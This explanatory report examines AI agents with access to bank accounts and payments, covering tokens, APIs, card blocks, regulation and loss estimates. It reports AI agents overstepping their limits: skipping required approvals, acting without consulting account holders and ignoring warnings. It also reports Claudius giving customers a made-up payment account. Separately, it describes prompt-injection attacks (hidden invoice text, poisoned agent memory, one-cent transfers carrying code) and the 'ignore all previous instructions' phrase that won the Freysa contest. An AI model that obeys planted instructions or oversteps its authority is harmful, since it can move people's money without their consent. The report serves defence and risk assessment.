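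A card number is less dangerous than a bank password because an agent can buy things with it but can't use it to add a payee or send a wire, and the customer can dispute a charge. Fraud and liability are more plausible reasons for JPMorgan's card block than fear of losing deposits, since no deposits are at stake. Some payment executives told the Journal that they already see more returns from agents' purchases and more fraud, such as purchases from fake shops that never deliver. Competition between companies over whose technology agents will use to pay may also influence JPMorgan's decision.

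Executives at other large banks think it is difficult or impossible to detect and block agents. When deciding whether to approve a card payment, the issuer typically sees the merchant, the amount and the card details, but not how the buyer moved through the shop's website. The Journal's sources didn't explain how JPMorgan recognises an agent.

Chase cardholders can still let an agent shop through Stripe's Link wallet, which can create a one-time virtual card (a card number without a plastic card) for the exact amount of a purchase. The agent pays with the virtual card, and Stripe then charges the customer's Chase card. Merchants complain that returns are harder to process and that these purchases cost them more on average because the virtual card counts as a commercial card.

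Link also uses agentic tokens from Visa and Mastercard. These are substitute card numbers for agents and can carry the user's limits and information about what she wants to buy. JPMorgan has been slow to adopt them.

If the studio had a Chase card and JPMorgan applied the same policy to business customers, the bank might decline the agent's $200 purchase of supplies. The $49 subscription would probably still go through if the software company charged a card on file.

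### How an agent could identify itself

Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol for telling companies that a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to the National Law Review. If the message were only a label, any program could send it and pass as Muse. Signing web requests would make Muse harder to impersonate. The agent's developer creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including details such as the website's address and the time. The bank checks the signature with the published key. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and the signed time lets the bank reject an old signature that someone has copied.

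The card networks are working on identification too. Mastercard announced in 2025 that it would register and authenticate agents before they could make purchases, according to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*. An agentic token can indicate whether the agent is trusted. Walmart says it will let customers authorise agents and will distinguish agents' purchases from customers' own.

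If banks could reliably identify agents, they could record an agent's actions separately from the owner's and give the agent a lower spending limit. They could also block one company's agent without locking the owner out of her account. But they would still need bot detection, because a thief's program could leave out the signature that identifies agents and pretend to be a person.

A valid signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not whether the customer wanted the payment. If a prompt injection in an invoice causes Muse to pay a forged account number, the bank still receives a correctly signed request from the real Muse. Identifying the agent also doesn't determine who bears the loss, or stop the agent from moving deposits to a bank that pays more interest.

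Identification also makes agents easier to block. In September, Amazon blocked Muse from making purchases. If banks turn away every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to make their agents look like customers. To encourage developers to identify their agents, banks would have to give those agents access that anonymous programs can't get. So far, most banks that offer agents any access let them only read account data.

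## Connecting an agent through a programmatic interface

Some business account providers let agents make payments as well as read account data. Mercury, which serves many US start-ups, has an API that lets software check balances, prepare payments and send them. If the studio kept its $20,000 there, the agent could pay the invoice without opening a login page or knowing the owner's password.

### From approval to cut-off

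The agent's software first sends the owner's browser to the provider's website, where she logs in, passes the second check on her phone, sees the requested access and approves it. Most providers use OAuth, a standard way to grant access without sharing a password. According to Mercury's *Start OAuth2 web flow*, the request identifies the software, the access requested and the address to which Mercury should return the user. It also includes a random value of at least eight characters. The software checks that the same value comes back, which stops an attacker from substituting an approval for a different account.

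Users can give an agent only the permissions they have themselves. The consent screen of Fintoc, a Latin American payments company, shows only the permissions included in the user's own role, so an employee who can't make payments can't authorise an agent to make them.

After the approval, the software receives an access token with a scope. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so for longer access the software also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Stripe ends this access 14 days after the original approval, however often the software gets new tokens, according to Stripe's *Treasury for agents*. The owner then has to approve the agent again.

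She can also create a token on a settings page and put it into the agent's software herself. Mercury's *Getting Started* describes three types. A read-only token can fetch all the data in the account. A read-write token can also send money without anyone's approval and add payees. A custom token permits only the actions she selects. Anyone who steals a token can use it, and a prompt injection could get the language model to reveal a token that appears in the text it reads, so the software should keep tokens out of that text.

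Mercury accepts read-write tokens only from internet addresses that the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen token is of little use from any other address. It also removes permissions that a token hasn't used for 45 days and deletes tokens that go entirely unused for that long, according to its *API Token Security Policies*. An agent that pays by API only once a quarter would lose its permission to make payments before the next one was due, and the owner would have to create a new token.

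With the token in place, the agent's software sends a request with named fields for the account, payee, amount and payment method. The server checks the token's scope and replies with either an error code or a record of the payment. In Mercury's *Send Money*, a successful payment moves from "pending" to "sent", and an unsuccessful one ends as "cancelled", "failed", "reversed" or "blocked". The agent can read this status without interpreting a web page.

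To end the agent's access, the owner revokes the token in her account settings. The agent's later requests fail, but her password and her colleagues' access stay the same. At Stripe, revocation covers only the account she is viewing, so an agent connected to two accounts may keep access to the other. Revoking a token doesn't recall payments the agent has already sent.

### The $3,800 invoice by API

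The supplier first has to become a payee. The owner can type in its bank details, or Mercury can invite the supplier to enter them. With an invitation, an agent doesn't have to copy the details and risk misreading a digit. The invitation should go to an email address the studio already had, because a forged invoice may list the fraudster's address.

The agent reads the invoice, finds the supplier in the list of payees and requests a payment of $3,800. With Mercury, this can be a direct request, which sends the money at once and bypasses the company's approval rules, or a queued request, which waits until a person approves it in Mercury's dashboard. The studio wants the agent only to propose this payment, so it should give the agent a custom token that can queue requests but not send money.

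Mercury's *Request to send money* says that whoever created the token can't approve the payment. If the owner wants to approve the invoice herself, a colleague with suitable permissions has to create the token. The owner then makes the usual call to the supplier and approves the payment. Mercury doesn't notify the agent of the approval, so the agent has to keep checking the request's status. Once the payment is under way, Mercury can send updates automatically.

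The agent now has about three steps: find the payee, send the request and check the result. At the 98 percent success rate per step used earlier, it would complete all three about 94 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the 12 browser steps.

### Trying again after a timeout

Suppose the studio had chosen the direct route and the connection failed just after the agent sent the request. As in the browser, the agent can't tell whether the bank received it. But here it can safely send the request again, because each request carries an idempotency key, such as "supplier-invoice-1047", that lets the bank recognize a repeat.

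If the first request never arrived, Mercury creates the $3,800 payment now. If it did arrive, Mercury makes no second payment and returns the original payment's details with error code 409, which signals a conflict (Mercury's *Send money to a recipient*).

The key has to identify the invoice rather than the attempt. If the agent makes up a new key when it retries, the server treats the request as a new payment. Ordinary code should therefore build the key from the invoice number and save it before sending anything, so that the software can find it after a crash. The code should also treat a 409 reply as a sign that the payment exists, because an agent that reads it as a failure may retry with a different key.

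Mercury has a second safeguard for that mistake. It rejects a payment if the same account has sent the same amount to the same payee by the same method within 24 hours, even under a different key. This wouldn't catch an agent that switches from a bank transfer to a wire, or one that tries again two days later. The request can also include a setting that skips the check, which the studio's software shouldn't let the model use, because agents have ignored warnings so they could continue with a task.

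Keys can also expire. Treasury Prime, which supplies banking APIs, keeps each one for seven days, after which the same key can create a new payment. If the studio's agent found the invoice still marked unpaid on day eight and retried the payment, it could pay twice, so the studio needs its own lasting record of what it has paid.

Mercury checks queued payments for duplicates only when the agent creates the request. If the agent requests payment for the same invoice twice, more than a day apart, both requests could be waiting when the owner logs in, and she would have to notice the duplicate.

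### How much each kind of interface allows

Some APIs cannot make payments. Variable recurring payments, a British form of open banking, let a customer approve a series of payments in advance. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server presents a provider's functions as tools that a language model can call. The table compares the main kinds of access by the most that each normally allows an agent to do with payments.

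| Kind of access | Highest payment right | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Open banking, US | Read | No payment function |
| Payment initiation, UK and EU | Propose a payment | The customer approves each payment at her bank |
| Variable recurring payments, UK | Pay within limits | The bank enforces caps in the customer's consent |
| Business-account API | Anything from reading to adding payees | The token's scope |
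| Business-account MCP server | Usually propose a payment | A person approves, usually in the provider's own system |
| Stablecoin wallet | Pay within limits, or spend everything if the agent holds the key | Rules in the token's or wallet's code |

### Open banking and Section 1033 in the United States

In the United States, customers usually connect an app to their bank through an intermediary such as Plaid. Read-only access of the kind JPMorgan still allows is enough for the first of the studio's jobs, if the studio's bank offers it for business accounts. Some connections also reveal the account and routing numbers, which a company with access to the ACH network could use to pull money from the account. An owner who wants only balances checked should not grant access to those numbers.

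The legal basis for this access is Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement that right. Partly to replace screen scraping, the rule would have required banks to share data through a software interface, free of charge, with third parties the customer authorised.

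Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first deadline for the largest banks, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB had reopened the rule in August 2025, and a year later it sent a new proposal to the White House for review. It still had not finalized a replacement when the National Law Review described the banks' October restrictions on agents.

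Consumers therefore still have the legal right, but no enforceable rule specifies how banks must provide the data or what they may charge. In practice, an agent's access depends on contracts between banks and intermediaries.

The proposal wasn't public when it went for review. The CFPB was considering letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones, according to a Ballard Spahr law firm analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts in Berry (2026), *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, say either banks or financial technology companies will probably sue over the result, depending on how the fees work.

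JPMorgan received about 1.89 billion requests for customer data in June 2025, and customers directly triggered only 13 percent of them, according to an internal memo that CNBC saw and Al Bayan reported. The bank blamed intermediaries for overloading its systems with requests. But some background requests also serve customers, such as an overnight refresh that updates a balance before morning.

Plaid sent more than half of the requests and could have owed $300 million a year under the fees JPMorgan was planning. If June was a typical month, that comes to less than 2.7 cents a request. Charges per request would cost the most for agents that monitor accounts constantly. At that rate, checking one balance every hour would cost up to about $19 a month, while checking it daily would cost about 80 cents. JPMorgan and Plaid later agreed on paid access, so actual prices may differ.

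A new rule may not help the studio much, because Section 1033 protects consumers and the 2024 rule didn't cover business accounts. The 2024 rule also dealt with access to data and wouldn't have required a bank to carry out an agent's payments. For consumers, it is still unsettled who counts as an authorised representative, and the answer could decide whether a company like Meta can demand data for its agent.

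### Payment initiation in the UK and EU

British and European banks have to accept payment requests from licensed outside companies. In payment initiation, the company sends the bank the payee and amount, and the customer approves the payment with her bank, normally using multi-factor authentication. An agent that works through such a company can propose the $3,800 payment, but the owner still has to approve it. The agent's developer needs a licence or a licensed partner.

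With variable recurring payments, the customer doesn't have to approve each payment. Under the UK's open banking standard, she gives a consent that limits the size of each payment and the total over a period such as a week or a month. The consent can also name the recipient's account and an end date. When the agent's provider requests a payment, the bank checks it against these terms and rejects anything above the limits. The customer can withdraw her consent without changing her password.

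A British studio could cap an agent's payments to a shop at £100 each and £200 a month. But the cap applies to each consent separately, so three shops with the same cap would let the agent spend £600 a month. To keep the total at £200, the owner would have to divide it between the shops in advance, perhaps as £80, £60 and £60. The agent then couldn't spend one shop's unused allowance at another.

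Few shops accept variable recurring payments. The only use that Britain's largest banks must support is "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. Paying a business this way depends on commercial agreements, and the industry chose to start with regular payments such as utility bills. The EU's payment services directive requires banks to support payment initiation but not variable recurring payments.

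### Business accounts and MCP servers

With an ordinary API, a programmer decides in advance which request the software will send at each point. An MCP server instead gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. The language model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server checks the token before carrying out the call. The protocol had more than 6,400 registered servers by February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*.

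Mercury's MCP server, which is still in beta, connects to tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. It began as a read-only service, but an agent can now request a payment to an existing payee or a transfer between the company's own accounts. Older connections don't gain these rights until the owner approves them. Before any money moves, someone must approve the request in Mercury itself, not just by typing "yes" to the agent in a chat. This applies even if the company's rules would normally let the payment through.

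Mercury advises that after an uncertain result, the agent should look for an existing request before creating another. If the agent skips this check, the studio may have two requests in the queue, but the money stays in the account until someone approves them.

Stripe's MCP server can also set up new payees, though this function is still in public preview. By default, the user has to approve any action that moves real money.

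Meow, a financial technology company, offers agents the widest range of functions. The company says in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) that an agent can apply for an account, issue cards and request bank transfers and wires. The customer can switch each payment type on or off and set daily and per-transaction limits. By default, an agent can't move money on its own, but The Next Web reports that a business can raise the thresholds and require fewer approvals.

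Meow lets customers approve payments in Claude, by text message or on Telegram. These approvals are convenient but, like texted security codes, add little protection if the agent can read and answer the owner's messages. Crawford says customers complete sensitive actions through a secure link rather than in the chat. A customer should test whether that applies to every payment before relying on it.

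Schwab's MCP server does more than the read-only connection its executives first described. According to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server*, clients in a small pilot can use Claude to study their portfolios and, if their accounts are enabled for Schwab's thinkorswim trading platform, to prepare and place trades with their involvement. The model can't move clients' money, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). This rule stops an agent from sending savings to a stranger, but the client can still lose money on a bad trade.

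### Stablecoin wallets

Whoever holds a stablecoin wallet's secret key can spend everything in it, so an agent should have narrower access. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, a survey of payment systems for agents by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, describes two ways to provide it.

The owner can grant an allowance, which lets the agent's address move up to a set amount of a token. The token's code rejects any transfer above what remains. An allowance of $200 is a total rather than a monthly cap, so the owner has to renew it once the agent has spent it. The other option is a wallet controlled by a program on the blockchain. The program checks each payment against the owner's rules, which can include a limit on spending in a given period.

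Blockchains such as Ethereum have a partial equivalent of the idempotency key. Each transaction from an ordinary address carries a sequence number that the network accepts only once, so resending the same signed transaction can't pay twice. The agent can still pay twice if it signs a new transaction with the next number.

These wallets are better suited to software that buys data or computing power in very small amounts. In x402, a protocol for such purchases, a service replies to a request with a price and a payment address, and the agent pays and repeats the request with proof of payment. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues argue that card networks poorly suit frequent small payments because each payment needs its own authorization. The studio makes few payments, and its suppliers may not accept stablecoins.

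### What an API doesn't fix

A token can still give an agent more access than it needs. At Mercury, one permission covers both submitting and approving staff reimbursements. An agent given this permission to file the owner's expenses can also approve other people's claims if the owner can. According to its *Security best practices*, Mercury pays approved claims at 1:49 p.m. Eastern time each weekday without further confirmation. The money goes to the person who submitted the claim, so an outsider would struggle to collect it. But an employee could get an inflated claim approved by hiding an instruction to the agent in a receipt.

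The permission to manage budgets also lets an agent in effect change a limit, because the agent can immediately raise the amount per person in a published budget. Mercury doesn't allow this for a budget linked to an active card issued to an agent. The studio's agent needs neither permission.

An interface can also offer too few functions. Mercury's MCP server can't add payees or issue cards. For the studio this is mostly an advantage, since the owner wants to keep those rights. But if she gives the agent her password to get around a missing function, the agent gets every right that the token withheld. The agent also can't use an account API to buy from a shop that accepts only cards. It can check the balance and prepare the invoice payment by API, but it will probably need a card for the subscription and the supplies.

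An agent can also pay the wrong payee through an API. When it selects a saved payee, it can't mistype the account number, but it can choose the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. If the saved details came from a forged invoice, the server still sends the money, because the token is valid, the payee is already saved and the amount is affordable. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call the general problem "misuse under valid authorization". With a direct request, the owner has no final page on which to notice the mistake.

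An API doesn't correct an agent's reasoning, as the miscalculated refunds in Bank-World showed, and it lets errors spread faster. Some payment APIs take amounts in cents and others, including Mercury's, in dollars. If the studio's software sends cents to an API that uses dollars, a $49 payment becomes $4,900 and a $200 payment becomes $20,000, the studio's whole balance. The same code would repeat the error in every payment it handles. An idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because each payment would be a separate request with its own key. An API can also accept many payments in the several minutes a browser agent might take to make one.

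Mercury advises customers with many payees to send payments one at a time, record each result immediately and slow down if a request fails. It also provides a sandbox, a test version where the studio could catch a mix-up between cents and dollars before moving real money. For live payments, software should stop at the first unexpected reply, and a person should approve any amount the studio can't afford to lose.

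| | Browser, with the owner's password | API, with an access token |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | About 12 steps on pages that can change; trying again after an unclear result may pay twice | A few structured requests; trying again with the same idempotency key is safe while the provider keeps the key |
| Scope | Everything the owner can do, unless the bank offers a restricted login | Only what the token permits, though one permission may cover several actions |
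| Records | The bank's log shows the owner's login | The provider can link each request to a token and give each payment a status |
| Revocation | The owner has to change her password | The owner cancels the token and keeps her password |
| Coverage | Almost any site the owner can use, unless it blocks agents | Only providers and functions with an API; US consumer accounts are mostly read-only |

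## How an agent with payment rights loses money

An agent can pay the wrong person, pay the wrong amount or order the wrong quantity even if nobody attacks it. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent may reason correctly about a payment and still send a faulty instruction, for example by getting a unit conversion wrong. Suppose the studio's owner asks for 12 notebooks and the shop sells them in packs of 12. An agent that types 12 into the quantity box orders 144. The $200 monthly cap stops the order if the notebooks cost $4 each ($576 in total), but not if they cost $1 each ($144).

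The owner can find errors like this by comparing each payment with the invoice or request behind it. She should look first at new payees, amounts ten or a hundred times the usual size, and identical payments close together. The agent's own summary is a poor check, because an agent that misread the invoice will probably repeat the mistake in its report.

An agent can also waste money without breaking any rule. If it spends $200 a month at the three permitted shops on things nobody needs, every payment stays within the cap, and the studio loses $2,400 a year.

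### Shops run by agents

The start-up Andon Labs has been testing an agent's judgement with real money since April 10, 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a small boutique in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a debit card and the goal of making a profit, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026). Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, and it has hired two clerks.

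Luna, an AI agent running a shop, ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. It bought so many candles that Bloomberg put them in a headline, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna had permission to do all of this. An agent with a spending limit can still waste all the money up to that limit.

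The shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in revenue to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. After five months, the shop had taken in around $20,000, or roughly $133 a day, and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment.

Foolish purchases explain only part of the loss. The founders, not Luna, signed the lease, and five months' rent comes to $37,500. Running the AI cost about $20,000. If the revenue went back into the budget, total spending was about $60,000, which would leave an implausibly small $2,500 for stock, renovation and the clerks' wages. Andon Labs therefore probably paid some of the bills from other funds, which would make the true loss larger than the $40,000 drop in the budget.

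The shop is also an imperfect test of what an agent does alone. Andon Labs cofounder Axel Backlund said people always supervise high-risk decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*.

In August, Luna dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the staff policy it wrote itself, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The incident is a more useful warning sign than the balance because an agent that forgets its own staff rules may also forget a budget.

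Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on Project Vend. In 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The biggest drop came from metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid for them. For a while, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

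Claudius later ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The experiment lost hundreds of dollars, according to a headline listed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The sums were small, but the reporters needed no technical skill. Persuasion also worked on Freysa, an agent that held $50,000 in cryptocurrency and had instructions never to transfer it. In a public contest, people paid a fee to try to get it to transfer the money. The winner asked it to ignore all previous instructions, according to a security executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*.

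### How planted text becomes a payment

Prompt injection lets an attacker influence an agent without talking to it. Suppose an attacker emails the studio a copy of the $3,800 invoice with a new account number and a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. Both are in white letters on a white background, so the owner sees a normal invoice. But the agent's software extracts all the text, including the white letters, and passes it to the language model along with the owner's request. The model treats the new number as the supplier's, adds it as a payee and requests the payment. If the agent's token permits both actions, the bank sends the money.

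A line planted in an invoice can look like the notice a real supplier would include after changing banks. A filter for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would miss it, and a person who could read the line might believe it too. On a web page, the planted text could be a product review that sends the agent to a different shop.

An attacker can also plant text in the account's own records, because anyone who knows the account number can send a small payment with a message attached. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the security firm's tests of this attack on its own business account, at a bank whose AI assistant could add payees.

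The researchers hid text containing code in an invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee. The assistant repeated the text in its answer, and the bank's website ran the code as part of the customer's logged-in session. The researchers' code only read the customer's email address. A thief's code could have sent the bank other requests, and only multi-factor authentication could then have stopped the thief from emptying the account.

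In a second test, the researchers split the text between two one-cent transfers, and the assistant put it back together when asked about recent transactions. This test was less realistic because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the assistant. They reported the flaw on July 13, 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later.

Blue41, another security firm, found that a €0.01 transfer could make a European bank's assistant show the customer a convincing phishing message. The attacker would rely on the customer, rather than the agent, to make the mistake.

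Planted text can also take effect much later. Agents that run for months keep notes from one session to the next, and Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant false information in them. If the studio's agent records a false claim in May that the supplier has changed banks, it may pay the fraudulent account in June, even if the June invoice is genuine.

A request to pay a new account is the clearest warning sign, especially just after the agent has read a document from outside. Other warning signs are tiny incoming payments with strange messages and an agent that starts doing something unrelated to its task.

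### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, a set of tests that researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues published in 2024, was one of the first to measure this risk with banking tasks. An agent manages a simulated account and gets ordinary requests, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The testers plant instructions, such as to send money to the attacker, in the file or in the description of an incoming payment. They then check separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

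Developers now report similar attack success rates for their own products. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own browser tests with safeguards on, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic has since released several newer models. A rate from browser tests may not apply to payments, and the attackers in a developer's own tests may be less persistent than thieves.

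The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks and so has an interest in protecting their deposits, thinks agents shouldn't have access to financial accounts yet. It warns that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account, and calls the models' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

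Attacks that succeed only 1 percent of the time are still dangerous, because attackers can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, attempts aren't independent. An agent that ignores one version of a malicious invoice will probably ignore a near copy, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to thousands of businesses. If the agents of a million customers each read one hostile page a month, a 1 percent success rate would mean 10,000 successful attacks a month.

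Whether such a rate is good enough depends on the agent's payment rights. The institute's warning about emptied accounts applies to an agent that can spend the whole balance, not to one with read-only access or a $200 monthly cap.

### Fake shops and impostor agents

A fraudster can also deceive an agent without planting instructions. An agent looking for the cheapest printer paper compares prices, stock and reviews, and a fraudster who builds a fake shop can make up all three. The agent then follows its own instructions correctly, choosing the lowest price, and pays for paper that never arrives.

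The payment executives who told the Wall Street Journal about agents buying from fake shops gave no amounts or number of cases. Agents still make few card purchases, according to *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026). People fall for fake shops too, and consumers in the United States reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Showing that agents are worse than people at spotting fake shops would require comparing their loss rates on similar purchases.

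The studio avoids most of this risk by limiting the agent to three shops. An owner who lets an agent shop anywhere should watch for prices far below other shops' prices, and for sellers that want a bank transfer or stablecoins instead of a card. A missing delivery may be the first sign she notices, so she should check that orders have arrived before the deadline for disputing the charge.

An impostor agent is a program that falsely claims to act for a customer. It might contact the studio's bank and ask to move money. A fraudster could also offer a fake assistant app and wait for users to connect their accounts. American Banker describes the first case as the reverse of a familiar scam, in which a caller claims to be the customer's bank. Banks have long taught customers to distrust such callers, and now a bank has to work out who is behind a login. There is less evidence for impostor agents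 than for fake shops, and most of it is warnings. A customer should treat an approval request or security code she didn't expect as a sign that someone else is trying to get into her account.

### Acting beyond instructions

An agent sometimes does things its user never asked for, even when no attacker is involved. Most of the evidence in banking comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the Axios report on agents inside customer accounts.

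Mills later told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) about an agent that had called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She also said that the agents were mostly following instructions and weren't draining customers' accounts. Her reporting is therefore evidence of unwanted actions, but not of stolen or lost money.

A bank cannot easily judge whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, because it sees the agent's actions but not what the customer asked for. If an agent moves $5,000 into savings, the customer may have requested that transfer, or she may have said something vague, such as "sort out my finances". The agent may also have followed instructions planted in text it read.

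In simulations, researchers know exactly what the agent's instructions were. Some Bank-World attempts skipped a required approval, which shows that agents can break an explicit rule, although no real money moved.

Scripps News' *Interactive* gives a hypothetical example of an assistant that moves $100,000 somewhere its user never intended. In the same piece, security analyst Jake Williams describes a rogue agent as one that pursues its task in a way its developer or user didn't anticipate.

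A vague goal leaves an agent more room to overstep than a specific one. "Keep our software costs down" could lead it to cancel a subscription the studio needs, while "renew this subscription if it costs $49" leaves it little to decide. The early signs of overstepping often don't involve a payment. An agent may email a supplier, start a free trial or contact customer support without permission. The owner is more likely to find these actions in the agent's activity log than in her bank statement.

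### Leaked credentials

A thief who gets the agent's password, token or card number can spend money without going through the agent. To stop him, the owner has to change the password or cancel the token or card. Switching the agent off or making it more resistant to prompt injection won't stop the thief.

Credentials can leak from the company that stores them, from a log file, or from another program the agent uses. Mao and colleagues note that prompt injection may also make an agent reveal or misuse a password, whereas people can learn to recognise attempts to trick them into revealing one.

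Callsign, which sells fraud prevention, argues that a stolen agent token is hard for a bank to detect because a request sent through an API has no typing or mouse movements to compare with the customer's. The argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence of an actual theft. The bank can still check where a request comes from, as Mercury does when it accepts read-write tokens only from listed internet addresses.

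The thief may also take over the user's account with the agent company and give the agent new instructions. Positive Security points to a June 2026 report that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. Someone who took over an agent account in the same way could use every bank connection and card attached to it.

Ordinary card misuse still happens. Luna fired its clerk partly because the clerk had charged snacks to the shop's credit card, according to Slashdot.

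The owner can check for misuse of a token by comparing the bank's record of requests with the agent's log. A payment that appears only in the bank's record suggests that someone else sent it, especially if the agent was switched off at the time.

### Many agents withdrawing at once

The losses described so far affect one account at a time. If many agents withdraw deposits at the same time, they could endanger a bank, even if every customer has authorised the transfer their agent makes. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits and keeps the rest in cash or assets it can sell quickly. If withdrawals exceed what it has kept, it has to borrow or sell other assets, perhaps at a loss.

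Agents looking for better interest rates could drain deposits gradually, but a sudden run would need something to make them all act at once. Mao and colleagues note that many agents use similar models trained on overlapping data, so they may react alike to the same news. An attacker could exploit this by spreading a false report that a bank is in trouble. Senator Ruben Gallego asked a Treasury nominee, Rebekah Jurata, what should happen if agents looking for risk suddenly caused a bank run. FedScoop reports that she promised to coordinate with other regulators but proposed no specific safeguard.

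By 2017, users of Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund, had moved $268 billion of idle cash into it, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. This shows that people will move their money when an app makes it easy, but they did so over several years. Silicon Valley Bank's customers acted much faster, trying to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023 without help from AI agents. Agents might make such a run larger by also moving the money of customers who hadn't heard the news.

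Mao and colleagues argue that limits on individual agents can't prevent this kind of herding, because agents can cause harm together even if each stays within its permissions. They suggest using a wider range of models and adding circuit breakers that pause activity across a market. But tight limits would make a run smaller. A million agents could withdraw at most $249 million in a month if each had a $249 monthly limit, but $20 billion if each could move $20,000.

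The studio is unlikely to lose its $20,000 in a bank run, because federal deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at an insured bank. Its main risk is delayed access to the money, which could make it late in paying the supplier or its staff.

### An expected-loss calculation

The studio can estimate its average loss from prompt injection by multiplying four numbers. Suppose its agent reads 500 web pages, emails and documents a month, 1 in 1,000 contains an attack, 1 percent of attacks succeed, and a successful attack takes the whole $20,000. These numbers are invented, though the success rate is close to Anthropic's 2025 figure.

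500 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.005 successful attacks a month

0.005 × $20,000 = $100 expected loss a month

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but they differ in how uncertain they are and how much the owner can control them. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as above. The ranges are also invented.

| Input | Range | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read a month | 100 to 1,000 | $20 to $200 |
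| Share of pages that contain an attack | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | $1 to $1,000 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 0.1% to 10% | $10 to $1,000 |
| Money an attacker can take | $249 to $20,000 | About $1.25 to $100 |

The share of hostile pages is the largest source of uncertainty, because the owner can't measure it and it could plausibly vary by a factor of 1,000. It also depends on what the agent reads. The websites of three well-known shops are probably safer than an inbox that accepts invoices from anyone. The owner has the most control over the amount an attacker can take. If she limits the agent's spending to $249 a month, the expected loss falls from $100 to about $1.25, whatever the quality of the model.

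The $100 average is also misleading, because the studio would lose nothing in 99.5 percent of months and the entire $20,000 in its account in the other 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 6 percent over a year and 26 percent over five years. A business could easily absorb $100 a month, but losing $20,000 at once could leave the studio unable to pay its staff.

Many businesses may also lose money at the same time. If 1,000 studios faced the same odds independently, about five would lose their money each month. But if they all used the same agent, one newly discovered attack could work on hundreds of them at once after years without a loss. A company that insured them or promised refunds would need enough money to cover that month, and it couldn't calculate the amount from the average loss.

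If the agent wastes a tenth of the $200 supplies budget on foolish purchases, the studio loses $20 a month. That is about 16 times the expected loss from prompt injection when the $249 limit is in place and a person checks the supplier invoice.

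## Setting limits with a virtual card

The owner has more control over the amount an attacker can take than over the other three numbers in the expected-loss calculation. For purchases, she can reduce that amount in a few minutes by giving the agent a virtual card instead of her bank login. She can create the card for a single purpose, set limits on it and close it at any time without affecting her other cards.

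Three companies publish detailed rules for these cards. Stripe Issuing lets a business create cards for its own use. Mercury offers virtual cards made for agents. Privacy, a US service, creates virtual cards for consumers and charges the purchases to a linked bank account or debit card.

### How the issuer checks a purchase

Suppose the agent has spent $170 of a $200 monthly cap on a Stripe card and tries to buy $45 of printer paper. This purchase would bring the month's total to $215, so Stripe declines it during card authorization.

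The issuer makes that check using only the rules stored on its own servers, so a planted note claiming that the owner has raised the cap can fool the agent but can't change the cap. If the agent tries the payment again, the issuer will keep declining it until the cap resets.

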